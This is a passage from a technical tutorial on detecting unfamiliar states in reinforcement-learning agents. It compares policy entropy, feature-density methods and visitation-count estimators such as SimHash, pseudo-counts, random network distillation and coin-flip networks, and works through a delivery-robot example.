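If action 1 is even slightly better, this slope is positive for every d, so training keeps widening the gap, but more and more slowly as p approaches 1. In this simple case, reward training pushes the policy towards always taking the same action. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that entropy also falls as performance rises in language models trained with rewards.

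Developers often counteract this with an entropy bonus, which adds β times the policy's entropy to the training objective and encourages the agent to keep trying different actions. The slope then becomes

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂ − βd)

and training settles at d = (r₁ − r₂)/β. With a reward difference of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the gap is 10 and the entropy is 0.0005 nats. With β = 0.1, the gap is 1 and the entropy is 0.58 nats. The task, the state and the agent's experience could be the same in both cases.

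The bonus also affects entropy at the junction. With equal rewards and no bonus, the slope is zero at every value of d, so chance during training largely decides the final split. The robot may end up always turning left, with an entropy near zero. With a bonus, it settles at an even split, where the entropy is 0.69 nats.

An entropy bonus acts directly only on the states that the agent visits in training, so it raises entropy in familiar states, where a novelty detector needs it to be low.

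High entropy can also be useful to the agent. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* compares ways of choosing actions on new levels of the game Miner. The agent scored 5.1 times as much as random play when it sampled from its policy, but scored below random play in all six runs when it always took the most likely action. This is a counterexample to the assumption behind PEOC that acting well usually means acting non-randomly.

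Because of these effects, an entropy threshold set for one policy may be useless for another, even on the same task. Engineers should compare entropies only within one frozen policy and choose a new threshold after any retraining.

Some policies are so confident that different states get the same score. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the maximum probability rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between two logits exceeds about 17. Pearce and colleagues suggest dividing the logits by 10 before computing the entropy, which restores the differences. But saturation was rare in their image classifiers, and the previous section showed that temperature can change how states rank, so this rescaling is best kept for policies whose scores actually tie.

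### New inputs with familiar features

Suppose the robot only had to avoid walls, doors and people during training. Its network might have learned features for those but none for the floor's surface. The dry and flooded corridors could then produce the same values in the last hidden layer, which researchers call feature collapse. The logits would therefore be the same too, and so would all five scores from the previous section.

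Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much feature overlap contributes to entropy's errors. They trained a ResNet18, a common image network, on each of five datasets and used the other four as novel inputs. Entropy had an average AUROC of 0.884. A density model, which estimates how common a set of last-layer features was in training, reached 0.926. They attribute this gain of 4.2 percentage points to avoiding extrapolation and ambiguity, and the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score to new and familiar inputs whose features overlap. This split assumes that the density model's estimates were nearly perfect.

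The relative size of these effects varied a lot between datasets. For the classifier trained on pictures of clothing, extrapolation and ambiguity lowered the score by 9.7 points and overlap lowered it by 1.5. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 2.0 and 17.5. Networks pretrained on a large, varied collection of photographs and then adapted to a specific task did much better, averaging an AUROC of 0.995 with entropy alone. Broad pretraining may therefore preserve features that the narrower task would not have taught. But this test used datasets as different as satellite images and flowers, which are easier to tell apart than a flood and a waxed floor.

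Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), a method from Mukhoti and colleagues, measures ambiguity and novelty separately with a single network. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the network's features for the training images in each class, with a separate mean and covariance per class. A new image counts as novel if its features have low density under these Gaussians. If the density is high, entropy shows whether the image is ambiguous.

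The density score only works if new inputs don't land on familiar features. DDU therefore encourages the network's feature function f to satisfy

K₁ · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K₂ · d(x₁, x₂)

where d measures distance and K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound prevents a small change in the input from causing a very large change in the features. To encourage both, DDU combines residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, with spectral normalisation. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the latter as normalising each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input.

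In the digit experiment, two ordinary networks without these additions produced overlapping features for digits and clothing, while a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation kept them apart. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) reports a similar result on a toy dataset of two crescents of points. A standard softmax classifier was certain everywhere except on the boundary between the classes. A method meant to become uncertain away from the data failed to do so when it used an ordinary feed-forward network as its feature extractor.

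On photographs, the improvement from DDU was mostly modest:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, DDU feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.944 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.507 | 0.594 |

ImageNet-O is a deliberately difficult set of images outside ImageNet's thousand classes. With a ResNet-50 network, entropy was no better than guessing at detecting these images, and feature density was not much better.

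Engineers could adapt DDU to an agent by fitting one Gaussian for each action, but Mukhoti and colleagues tested it only on classifiers. Engineers would also have to decide whether to use spectral normalisation before training the agent. A network that preserves differences between inputs may also preserve harmless ones, so DDU could flag a new carpet as readily as a flood.

### The PEOC experiment

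Sedlmeier and colleagues tested entropy on reinforcement-learning agents. They used PPO to train 40 agents to play CoinRun, each on a different set of four levels for 2.5 million time steps. They kept only the eight whose return converged at the maximum of 10, as a developer would before deployment.

Each of the eight then played its own four levels for about 30,000 steps to supply the familiar states, and new levels for about 10,000 steps. Every state from the new levels counted as OOD. The researchers trained three other detectors on two thirds of the familiar states. One was an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images and flags those it reconstructs poorly. The other two, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, learn to separate real data from artificial outliers. The researchers tested all the detectors on the remaining familiar states and about as many OOD states.

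| Detector | Median AUROC | Range over eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, policy after first update | 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
| Entropy, final policy | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.76 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 | not listed |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 | not listed |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 | not listed |

The final policy, the one a developer would deploy, had the lowest median, and for at least one agent its entropy was barely better than guessing. The wide range fits Mukhoti and colleagues' finding that networks trained on the same data can give very different entropies for the same unfamiliar input, although the eight agents here also had different levels.

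The good result for the first snapshot is hard to reconcile with the theory behind PEOC, because training had hardly begun to lower entropy in familiar states. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network's convolutional layers first learn general features of the game's images, which help distinguish new states. Later training may replace these with features that matter for winning, which would be a form of feature loss. They left testing this explanation to future work.

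Alternatively, the early snapshot may have detected differences in appearance. An almost untrained policy probably has nearly maximal entropy everywhere, but tiny differences in entropy are enough for a good AUROC. Those differences might come from textures or backgrounds that vary between levels. Such a detector could score well on these labels but be of little use for telling whether the agent is in trouble.

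The labels also make the AUROC hard to interpret for agents that generalise. An agent that has learned to play CoinRun well on any level should be about as decisive on a new level as on an old one. Its entropy would then be low on both, and the AUROC would fall towards 0.5. A low AUROC could therefore mean either that the detector is poor or that the agent generalises well. Recording whether the agent succeeds on each new level would help to tell the two apart. Sedlmeier and colleagues raise the question of generalising policies but leave it open.

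### Evidence from later agents

*How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) noted that almost no studies had examined uncertainty in actor-critic agents, the family that includes PPO, and that most work on OOD detection used very simple environments. Larger comparisons have appeared since, but not all include entropy. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared fifteen detectors in six environments, but the detector families it lists do not include policy entropy.

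Their work raises a further doubt about PEOC's figures. Detector scores can change during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so they compare scores only at the same time step of matching episodes. Without that precaution, eight of their fifteen detectors appeared to find anomalies in normal episodes. Sedlmeier and colleagues pooled states from whole runs, so if entropy also changes over the course of a level, some of PEOC's AUROC could come from agents spending more time in certain parts of the new levels.

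Another test used robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that scores based on the uncertainty of the models' output tokens predicted task failure poorly. Comparing several sampled actions worked better, but drawing ten samples instead of one made the two models tested 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. Robots can also fail in familiar situations, so the result doesn't show how well token uncertainty detects novelty. The PEOC result still rests on eight policies, one game and one training algorithm.

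## Estimating how often training visited a state

The simplest way to keep visitation counts is in a table with one row per state. The training software adds 1 to a state's row each time the agent enters that state, and N(s) is the resulting count for state s.

A high 1/√N score, like high entropy, indicates an unfamiliar state. A state scores 1 after one visit, 0.1 after a hundred and 0.01 after ten thousand. The formula comes from research on exploration, which tries to send a learning agent to the parts of its environment it knows least about. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, kept a table of N(s, a), the number of times the agent took action a in state s, along with the rewards and next states that followed. Their algorithm MBIE-EB adds a bonus of β/√N(s, a) to the estimated reward, where β sets the size of the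 bonus. The bonus is large for an action the agent has rarely tried in that state and shrinks as the agent repeats it.

The bonus uses a square root because the typical error in an average of N noisy measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many measurements. Strehl and Littman proved that an agent using this bonus will very probably act clearly worse than the best policy on only a limited number of time steps. The limit is a polynomial in the number of states and actions, among other quantities, so the proof covers only environments where both are finite.

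An unvisited state has no score, because 1/√0 is undefined. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) adds 0.01 to the count before taking the square root, so a state with a count of zero scores 10.

### States, actions and transitions

Suppose the robot entered a dry corridor 10,000 times in training, went forward 9,990 times, stopped 10 times and never turned left. The state count is 10,000, but the state-action count for turning left is zero. State counts are enough to detect unfamiliar places. State-action counts can also detect an untried action in a familiar place, but they need more data because they divide each state's visits among the actions.

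Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, compared state counts with state-action counts as exploration bonuses in the Atari game Frostbite. The best score was 7,849 with state counts and 7,291 with state-action counts, and neither was better at every setting. They suggest that their policy was random enough to try most actions in a new state. A policy that goes forward 96% of the time is not that random, so counting actions as well as states may matter more for a deployed agent.

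Strehl and Littman's table also holds N(s, a, s′), the number of times action a in state s led to state s′. These counts could detect the robot that arrives at the parcel depot after its delivery instead of before, but only if that step into the depot never occurred in training.

### From exploration bonus to alarm

An exploring agent seeks out states with a high score, but a deployed agent with an alarm should slow down, stop or ask for help in them. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, point out that count bonuses are hard to learn from because they keep changing as the agent visits states, and let the agent observe the counts to solve this. An alarm instead needs counts that stay fixed after training. If the robot kept counting in the flooded corridor at ten images per second, the flood would have a count of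 600 after a minute, and the alarm would stop even though the policy had learned nothing about water.

Errors in the score also have different consequences for exploration and for alarms. If an exploration bonus is too high, the agent visits the state, the count rises and the bonus falls. An alarm has no similar correction, and if the flood gets a low score, the robot drives into it.

The scores 1/√N and 1/N rank states in the same order, so they have the same AUROC, and an alarm can use either. For exploration, the square root matters because the bonus has to be the right size relative to the reward. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof that an agent whose bonus is at most a constant times 1/N explores too little to guarantee near-optimal learning.

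Most of the evidence for the methods below comes from the game scores of exploring agents. These scores show that a method's counts helped agents explore, but they are only indirect evidence that the method would detect out-of-distribution inputs well.

### Why exact counts fail on images

If images must match pixel for pixel, N is zero for nearly every new image, whether the corridor is dry or flooded. For greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 brightness levels, the number of possible images has nearly 17,000 digits, so even ten million training steps almost never produce the same one twice. Sensor readings with several decimal places cause the same problem.

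All the fixes let similar states contribute to each other's counts. They differ in how they define similarity, what they store and how much computation a query takes.

### Grids and hash codes

A grid divides the range of each reading into intervals, and each cell has a count of the training visits that fell within it. If a robot's position is measured to the millimetre, for example, thousands of positions in the same half-metre cell share one count.

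Tang and colleagues tried this in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character explores rooms full of traps. They read the character's coordinates from the game's memory and divided them by a cell size. The average score was 2,598 with a cell size of 1, rose to 3,533 with 10, and fell to 1,921 with 60. Which values they included mattered even more. Adding the enemies' positions lowered the score from 5,661 to 1,672, because the agent kept earning bonuses as the enemies moved. If the robot's grid included the position of every passer-by, most scenes in a busy corridor would similarly have a count of zero.

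Grids become impractical with many readings, because the number of cells multiplies with each one. Ten readings with ten intervals each already make ten billion cells. SimHash, the main method in Tang and colleagues' paper, instead turns a state into a short code:

code(s) = sign(A · g(s))

Here g(s) is a list of D numbers that describes the state, and A is a k × D matrix of random numbers. Each row of A gives one weighted sum of the numbers in g(s). The signs of these k sums form the state's code, and a hash table counts how often each code occurred.

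For example, suppose g(s) contains floor brightness and motor current, each relative to its training average, and A has rows (0.6, −1.1), (−0.4, 0.9) and (1.3, 0.5).

| State | Brightness, current | Weighted sums | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry corridor | 2.0, 0.5 | 0.65, −0.35, 2.85 | + − + |
| Dry corridor, a moment later | 1.8, 0.7 | 0.31, −0.09, 2.69 | + − + |
| Wheels in the water | 2.0, 1.5 | −0.45, 0.55, 3.35 | − + + |
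| Both readings ten times too high | 20, 5 | 6.5, −3.5, 28.5 | + − + |

The two dry states share a code and therefore a count, while the flooded state has its own. But the state with broken sensors, in the last row, has the same code as the dry corridor, because SimHash compares only the angle between states, and multiplying every reading by ten doesn't change it. This hardly matters for images of similar brightness, but it would make an alarm miss some sensor faults. Adding a constant 1 to g(s) reduces the problem, since the constant doesn't grow with the readings.

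The code length k controls how finely SimHash separates states. If the angle between two states is θ degrees, the chance that all k signs agree is

(1 − θ/180)ᵏ

With k = 16, two states 10 degrees apart share a code 40% of the time. With k = 256, they do so less than once in a million times, and even states 1 degree apart share a code only 24% of the time. Tang and colleagues tried five lengths on raw images:

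| k | Score in Frostbite | Score in Venture |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,326 | 0 |
| 64 | 4,029 | 218 |
| 128 | 3,932 | 142 |
| 256 | 4,683 | 263 |
| 512 | 1,117 | 306 |

They explain that 16 signs allow only 65,536 codes, too few to separate states that differ in meaning. With 512 signs, trivial details of the Frostbite images changed the code, so every state appeared new. Yet 512 gave the best score in Venture, so engineers can't copy k, the number of signs, from one environment to another.

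The description g(s) also matters, because images can have similar pixels and different meanings. In Venture, hashing raw pixels raised the score from 121 to 263, and hashing the average colours of square blocks of the screen raised it to 616. Tang and colleagues also trained an autoencoder to produce the codes, and the score with those was 445. *CDE* (2025) applies SimHash to the last-layer states of a language model. An engineer could do the same with the last hidden layer of the robot's policy. But if that layer has the feature collapse described in the previous section, the flood and the dry corridor will get the same code at any k.

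A hash table stores one counter for each code that occurred. To save memory and time, Tang and colleagues used a count-min sketch, which keeps several fixed-length lists of counters. Each list has a prime number of counters, and the remainder after dividing the code by that prime selects one of them. The sketch returns the smallest of the selected counters. Different codes can share counters, so the sketch can overestimate a count but never underestimate it. An overestimate can make a new state look familiar and cause an alarm to miss it. With six lists of about a million counters each and a million different codes, a new code has a 6% chance of a count above zero, by their formula. With lists of 15 million, the chance is less than one in ten million. An ordinary hash table avoids this error and is usually practical for a sample of a few million states.

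### Pseudo-counts from a density model

Bellemare and colleagues derived counts from a density model, which learns how probable each state is from the states it has seen. Let p be the probability that the model gives a state. Now train the model on one more occurrence of that state and let p′ be its new probability. If these probabilities came from real counts, with N visits to this state among n visits in total, two equations would hold:

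p = N/n and p′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

The first gives n = N/p. Substituting this into the second and multiplying out gives p′N/p + p′ = N + 1, so N(p′ − p)/p = 1 − p′, and therefore

N = p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p)

This N is the pseudo-count. For a state with 2 visits out of 100, p = 2/100 and p′ = 3/101. The numerator is 0.02 × 98/101, or 1.96/101, and the denominator is 0.98/101, so N = 2, which matches the actual number of visits.

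The pseudo-count depends on how much one more occurrence of a state changes the probability p that the model assigns to it. If p rises from 0.0010 to 0.0020, the pseudo-count is about 1. If p rises only to 0.0011, the pseudo-count is about 10, because the model had already learned most of what it could from that state. A state that never appeared in training can still have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles states that did.

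If p′ equals p, the formula divides by zero and the pseudo-count N is infinite. If p′ is smaller than p, N is negative, so the method requires a model that never lowers a state's probability after training on that state. For images, p can be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. Software can then compute N from g = ln p′ − ln p, since N is close to 1/(eᵍ − 1) when p′ is very small.

Bellemare and colleagues compared pseudo-counts with real counts in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The chicken alternately waited and walked for 250,000 frames at a time. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at first and grew roughly in proportion to the real count. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts ranked the two positions correctly, but they were only a fraction of the real counts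 and the ratio between them was wrong, so an engineer can't assume that a pseudo-count of 10 means ten visits.

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) points out that these density models must output properly normalised probabilities and update exactly once per visit, which rules out many powerful models and ordinary batch training. An alarm must also discard the update after each query. Otherwise the density model gradually learns to treat the flood as familiar, as in the example of the robot that keeps counting.

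A much simpler density model counts features separately. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues, 2017) estimates the probability of each feature value as (N + ½)/(t + 1), where N is how often the value occurred in t steps, and multiplies these probabilities to get the density. The paper's example has three yes-or-no features, which could stand for wet floor, walls and obstacle. In each of three training steps, the robot saw walls but no water or obstacle. The table shows the estimates, including the paper's "naive" count, which is t times the density and doesn't require updating the model.

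| Wet floor, walls, obstacle | Real visits | Density | Naive count | Pseudo-count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.670 | 2.01 | 3.07 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.08 |

The flooded corridor in the second row has a lower count than the dry one but a higher count than the third state, which differs in every feature. The amount of computation depends on the number of features, not the number of possible states. But multiplying the probabilities treats the features as independent, so a new combination of common features can get a high count.

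### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduces random network distillation (RND), which measures novelty without estimating a density. A target network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor network trains on visited observations to reproduce that list. The novelty score is the squared difference between the two outputs, which should be small for observations like those in training and larger for others.

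They tested this on handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, which stood for a rarely visited state. The predictor's error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose.

The error in predicting the next camera image also falls with experience, but it stays high wherever the next image is random, so a television showing static would always look novel. RND avoids this because its target always gives the same output for the same observation. The predictor can also represent the target exactly, so a lack of capacity doesn't keep its error high.

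Burda and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor that copied the target perfectly would have no error anywhere, so every state would look familiar. They argue from the digit experiment that ordinary training doesn't generalise this far. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), however, lists the gradual disappearance of the signal as a serious drawback, along with sensitivity to how the target's random weights are chosen. An engineer who fits RND after the agent's training therefore has to choose how long to train the predictor. Too little training leaves a large error everywhere, and too much may remove the error on unfamiliar states.

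RND ranks states by novelty but doesn't count visits. Its error is the distance between the outputs of two networks, so an error of 0.3 may correspond to one visit in one setup and fifty in another. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target network's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

Input scaling is crucial because the target network can't adjust to the scale of its inputs. Burda and colleagues subtract a running average from each input, divide by its standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. Anyone using the networks as an alarm should freeze these statistics along with them.

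### Coin-flip networks

Lobel and colleagues found a way to make a network estimate the count itself. Each time the agent visits a state, the software flips d coins and stores the results with the state as a list of 1s and −1s. A network then learns to predict the list from the state. It can't do this perfectly, because the coins are random and the same state comes with a different list on each visit. The network minimises the squared error by outputting the average of the lists for that state.

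The size of this average reveals the count. After one visit, every entry is 1 or −1, and its square is 1. After many visits, the 1s and −1s mostly cancel. Let c₁ to c_N be the results of one coin over N visits, and let z be their average. Then

z² = (c₁ + … + c_N)²/N²

Multiplying out the square gives N terms cᵢ², each equal to 1, and other terms cᵢcⱼ, where i and j are different visits. Two independent fair coins agree as often as they disagree, so each cᵢcⱼ averages zero. The expected value of z² is therefore N/N², or 1/N. With two visits, for example, the average is 1, 0, 0 or −1 with equal probability, so its square averages ½.

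One coin gives a rough estimate, so the method averages z² over d coins, which gives a variance of (2/N² − 2/N³)/d. Lobel and colleagues use 20 coins. If the network learns the averages exactly, the typical error is then about 30% for a state with 100 visits and zero for a state with one visit. This is accurate enough for an alarm, which has to distinguish 1 visit from 100 but not 100 from 130.

Without a correction, this method is dangerous to use for alarms. On a state very different from its training data, the network tends to output values close to zero, as it does for states with very high counts. The flood might then get the highest estimated count of any state in the building. To prevent this, Lobel and colleagues add the output of a second, frozen network with random weights, scaled so that a new state starts with a count of about 1. During training, the main network learns to cancel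 this addition on visited states.

One control experiment replaced all the coin flips with zeros and kept the frozen network. States visited for the first time mostly scored high, and states with more visits scored almost zero. The control closely resembles RND, because the main network learns only to cancel a fixed random network. The coin flips make the score fall gradually, as 1/√N.

Lobel and colleagues compared the estimates with true counts in a 42-by-42 grid world that the agent saw as images. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flip network's estimates were close to the true counts. Pseudo-counts from PixelCNN, a neural density model, had the wrong scale and gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times. RND followed the order of the true counts better than PixelCNN did, but with much more scatter than the coin-flip network. This comparison is more direct evidence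 than a game score, but it covered only states the agent had visited, so it doesn't show how well the coin-flip network recognises unvisited states, which an alarm most needs to detect.

During training, the method also has to store the visited states. In Montezuma's Revenge, Lobel and colleagues kept 20 million of them and reserved 160 GB of memory, ten times as much as for their other experiments. With a smaller store, common states can be removed from it and later look new. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) nevertheless uses a coin-flip network to count pairs of prompts and responses, and describes pseudo-counts from density models as impractical for that purpose.

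A linear version needs neither coins nor training. For a state with feature vector x, Lobel and colleagues' analysis gives an expected inverse count of

xᵀC⁻¹x

where C is the sum of xxᵀ over all training states. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe the same formula as an elliptical bonus. If each state has its own feature, with the value 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, C holds the visit counts on its diagonal and the formula returns exactly 1/N. If some feature was zero throughout training, C has no inverse, but adding a small number such as 0.01 to its diagonal solves this. A new state with a 1 in that feature then scores at least 100, so this version doesn't mistake an unused feature for a familiar one.

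### Storage, cost and similarity

In the table, D is the length of the state description, k the length of the hash code and M the number of features.

| Method | What to store | Cost of one query | What makes two states alike | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact table | One counter per visited state | One lookup | Being identical | Count |
| Grid | One counter per visited cell | Rounding and one lookup | Choice of readings and cell size | Count for the cell |
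| SimHash | Random matrix and one counter per code | kD multiplications and one lookup | State description and k | Count for the code |
| Density model | The model | Two evaluations and a temporary update | The model | Estimated count, possibly on the wrong scale |
| Separate feature counts | One counter per feature value | M lookups, and a temporary update unless the count is naive | Choice of features | Estimated count |
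| RND | Two networks and input averages | One run of each network | Network design, random weights and training | Novelty ranking |
| Coin-flip network | Main network and frozen random network | One run of each network | Network design and training | Estimated count |
| Elliptical score | An M by M matrix | About M² multiplications | Choice of features | Estimated inverse count |

A SimHash query on a 52 by 52 pixel image with k = 256 takes about 700,000 multiplications, which is little work for a computer that already runs a neural network on every image. A large density model is the least convenient choice for an alarm that must run at every step, because the model has to be temporarily updated for each query.

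### Procedure

Engineers often have no visitation counts from training, only the finished agent and a sample of the states it trained on. They can still estimate the counts from these.

1. Find out how someone collected the sample. A random sample from the whole of training represents all the states that shaped the policy. If there is no sample, run the frozen agent in its training environment, but note that the resulting counts cover only places the final policy goes.
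2. Work out what a sample count means. If the sample has 100,000 states from 10 million training steps, a count of 5 suggests about 500 real visits. A count of zero doesn't prove that there were none. If the sample is random and its states are independent, there could still have been up to about 300, with 95% confidence.
3. Write down which differences should lower the count and which shouldn't. For the robot, a wet floor should, while a passer-by or a change in daylight probably shouldn't.
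4. Choose a description of the state to match. For a few physical readings, use a grid. For images, try the last hidden layer of the policy, and check that two states the alarm must separate have clearly different values there. If they don't, use features from another network.
5. Centre and scale the features with averages from the sample, then freeze those averages.
6. Set aside a fifth of the sample by whole episodes. Neighbouring images from one episode are nearly identical, so splitting an episode would make the held-out states look more familiar than they should.
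7. Build a SimHash table from the rest, starting at k = 16 and doubling. For each k, record the share of held-out states with a count of zero. This share is the false-positive rate of an alarm that goes off at zero. If it is high, k is too large. If most states fall into a handful of codes, k is too small.
8. If no k works well, try the elliptical score, which needs only one pass through the sample. Then try a coin-flip network with the frozen random network included. Draw one list of coin flips for each state in the sample and keep it for the whole of training. If the software flips new coins on each of 50 passes, a single visit will look like 50. If a ranking is enough, RND is simpler to train.
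9. Test the result on known cases. For a coin-flip network, add an artificial state to the sample 100 times before training, with new coin flips for each copy, and check that the estimate is near 100. For any method, rebuild the counts without one familiar place, such as the lift lobby, and check that its scores rise. Also try a black image and readings ten times too high.
10. Freeze everything before deployment. Store each score with the policy version, the description of the state and settings such as k, because a count means nothing without them.

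## When visitation counts give the wrong answer

The checks in the previous section catch some but not all bad rules for deciding which states are alike. Even an exact count can be poor evidence, because the environment may have changed in ways the camera image doesn't show, or the agent may have learned little from its visits.

### Cells that are too small or too large

Suppose the corridor is 20 metres long and the robot's state consists of its position along the corridor and the distance to the nearest object ahead. When the corridor is empty, the two readings add up to 20 metres, give or take 5 centimetres of sensor error. The training sample has 10,000 such states, spread evenly along the corridor. The robot is now at 16.2 metres, where the distance reading is normally 3.8 metres, but someone has left a crate 1.3 metres ahead.

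| Cell size | Count, corridor empty | Count, crate ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm by 1 mm | Almost always 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 m by 0.5 m | About 240 | 0 |
| 5 m by 5 m | About 2,500 | About 2,500 |

Only the middle cell size separates the crate from the empty corridor. With millimetre cells, sensor error spreads the training states over about two million cells, so about 99.5% of familiar states land in a cell with a count of zero. With 5-metre cells, readings of 3.8 and 1.3 metres fall in the same cell, so the crate gets the same count as the empty corridor.

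Even the middle cell size can give a familiar state a low count near the edge of a cell. A robot at 16.51 metres with a reading of 3.52 metres is in a familiar place with ordinary sensor error. But its position has just crossed into the next cell while its reading hasn't, and that combination occurred only about 6 times in training. An alarm that goes off below 10 visits would flag it. A simple fix is to keep a second grid, shifted by half a cell in both position and reading, and use the higher of the two counts. The familiar state then gets about 240 again, and the crate still gets zero.

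Pseudo-counts can also fail to fully separate similar states. In the Freeway experiment, Bellemare and colleagues found that the pseudo-count for the far side of the road rose slightly while the chicken was only waiting at the start, because the two scenes share some structure.

*Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the grid with learned codebooks to reduce edge effects and avoid an explosion in the number of cells. A neural network compresses the state and action into a list of numbers, which is cut into pieces. Each piece has its own codebook, a short list of typical vectors, and is replaced with the nearest entry. The entry numbers form a label, such as 3-14-7-1, and the software counts how often each label occurs. Eight codebooks of 16 entries each would need only 128 stored vectors but could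 produce about 4.3 billion labels.

Some entries may go unused during training, which makes the labels coarser than necessary. To prevent this, the method adjusts several entries for each training state, in proportion to their closeness to that state, instead of adjusting only the nearest one. Chen and colleagues report better scores than earlier methods on most of their tasks, with less computation.

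Codebooks have a weakness as alarms that grids don't, because they assign every input to the nearest entry, however far away it is. A flooded corridor could therefore get the same label as a dry one. Recording the distance to the nearest entry along with the label would help catch such cases.

### Novelty that doesn't matter

Now suppose a broken television in the lift lobby shows random static. Even on a screen of only 8 by 8 black or white dots, the exact pattern almost never repeats. If the count includes the pattern, the lobby almost always looks new, although the robot crosses it every day.

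RND's fixed target doesn't fully solve this, because the predictor still has to generalise from static it has seen to static it hasn't. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) notes that RND can work well as an exploration bonus even in random environments. Engineers should still test it on their own agent's sources of noise.

Averaging the pixels in each block of the image is a fix that takes little computation. If black is 0 and white is 1, the average of 64 random dots is between 0.375 and 0.625 about 95% of the time. A cell that covers this range would therefore give the screen a high count on most visits. But averaging also hides real objects that are small compared with the block.

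Another approach is to count only what the agent can influence. *Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an exploration method, A2C+CoEX, that extracts the parts of an image related to the agent's actions before counting. This would exclude the static, which the robot's actions don't affect. But it might also exclude the water in the flooded corridor until the robot had driven into it, when an alarm would come too late.

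Engineers can find irrelevant novelty by listing where the held-out familiar states with a count of zero occurred. If most occurred in the lobby, engineers should look for something there that keeps changing and decide whether it matters.

### A familiar view of a changed world

Suppose a cleaner puts clear polish on the corridor floor. The wheels now slip, but the camera image stays the same, so the count for going forward in this corridor is still 10,000.

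A theorem that Kim and Oh (2023), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-based Conservatism*, adapted from earlier work shows what such a count can guarantee. Let P* be the true probabilities of the next state after a given action in a given state, and let P̂ be the estimate that best fits n recorded examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

TV(P̂, P*) ≤ √(2 ln(|M|/δ)/n)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P̂ and P* give to any event, and |M| is the number of candidate models. The theorem assumes that the true model is one of the candidates. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.45 after 100 visits and 0.04 after 10,000. Below 20 visits, it is no help at all, because the distance can never exceed 1.

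However, P* describes the floor on which the robot collected its data. After 10,000 visits, the robot may have a very accurate model of the old floor, but those visits don't show how the polished floor behaves.

Counting transitions instead of states can help. Suppose that going forward failed to move the robot into the next cell on 100 of the 10,000 training attempts, or 1%, but fails 30% of the time on the polished floor. Neither outcome is new, so an alarm that looks for unseen transitions stays silent. An alarm that compares frequencies over 20 steps would expect 0.2 failures and see about 6. On the old floor, the chance of 6 or more failures is about 3 in 100 million. The cost is a delay, since the robot has already slipped several times before the alarm goes off. (Detectors based on dynamics models apply the same idea to predictions of the next state.)

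A changed goal can be even harder to detect. Suppose two people swap offices, so the robot should deliver a parcel to a different room. The corridors look the same and the robot moves through them as before, so no count of observations or transitions can reveal the change unless the agent's input includes the goal. If the input includes the room number, the software can count combinations of state and goal, and a familiar corridor with a new destination gets a count of zero. In CoinRun, the coin is visible, so counts of images could register its new position, but counts of the agent's position alone could not.

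### Many visits, little skill

Reinforcement-learning agents often start by acting almost at random. Suppose the robot spends 200,000 of its first million training steps in a cluttered storeroom, mostly bumping into shelves. It then learns that the storeroom brings no reward and avoids it for the remaining nine million steps. The storeroom has one of the highest counts in the building, but the final policy may be unable to get the robot out of it.

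State-action counts don't solve this. If the robot chose its four actions equally often, each has about 50,000 visits, including the right one.

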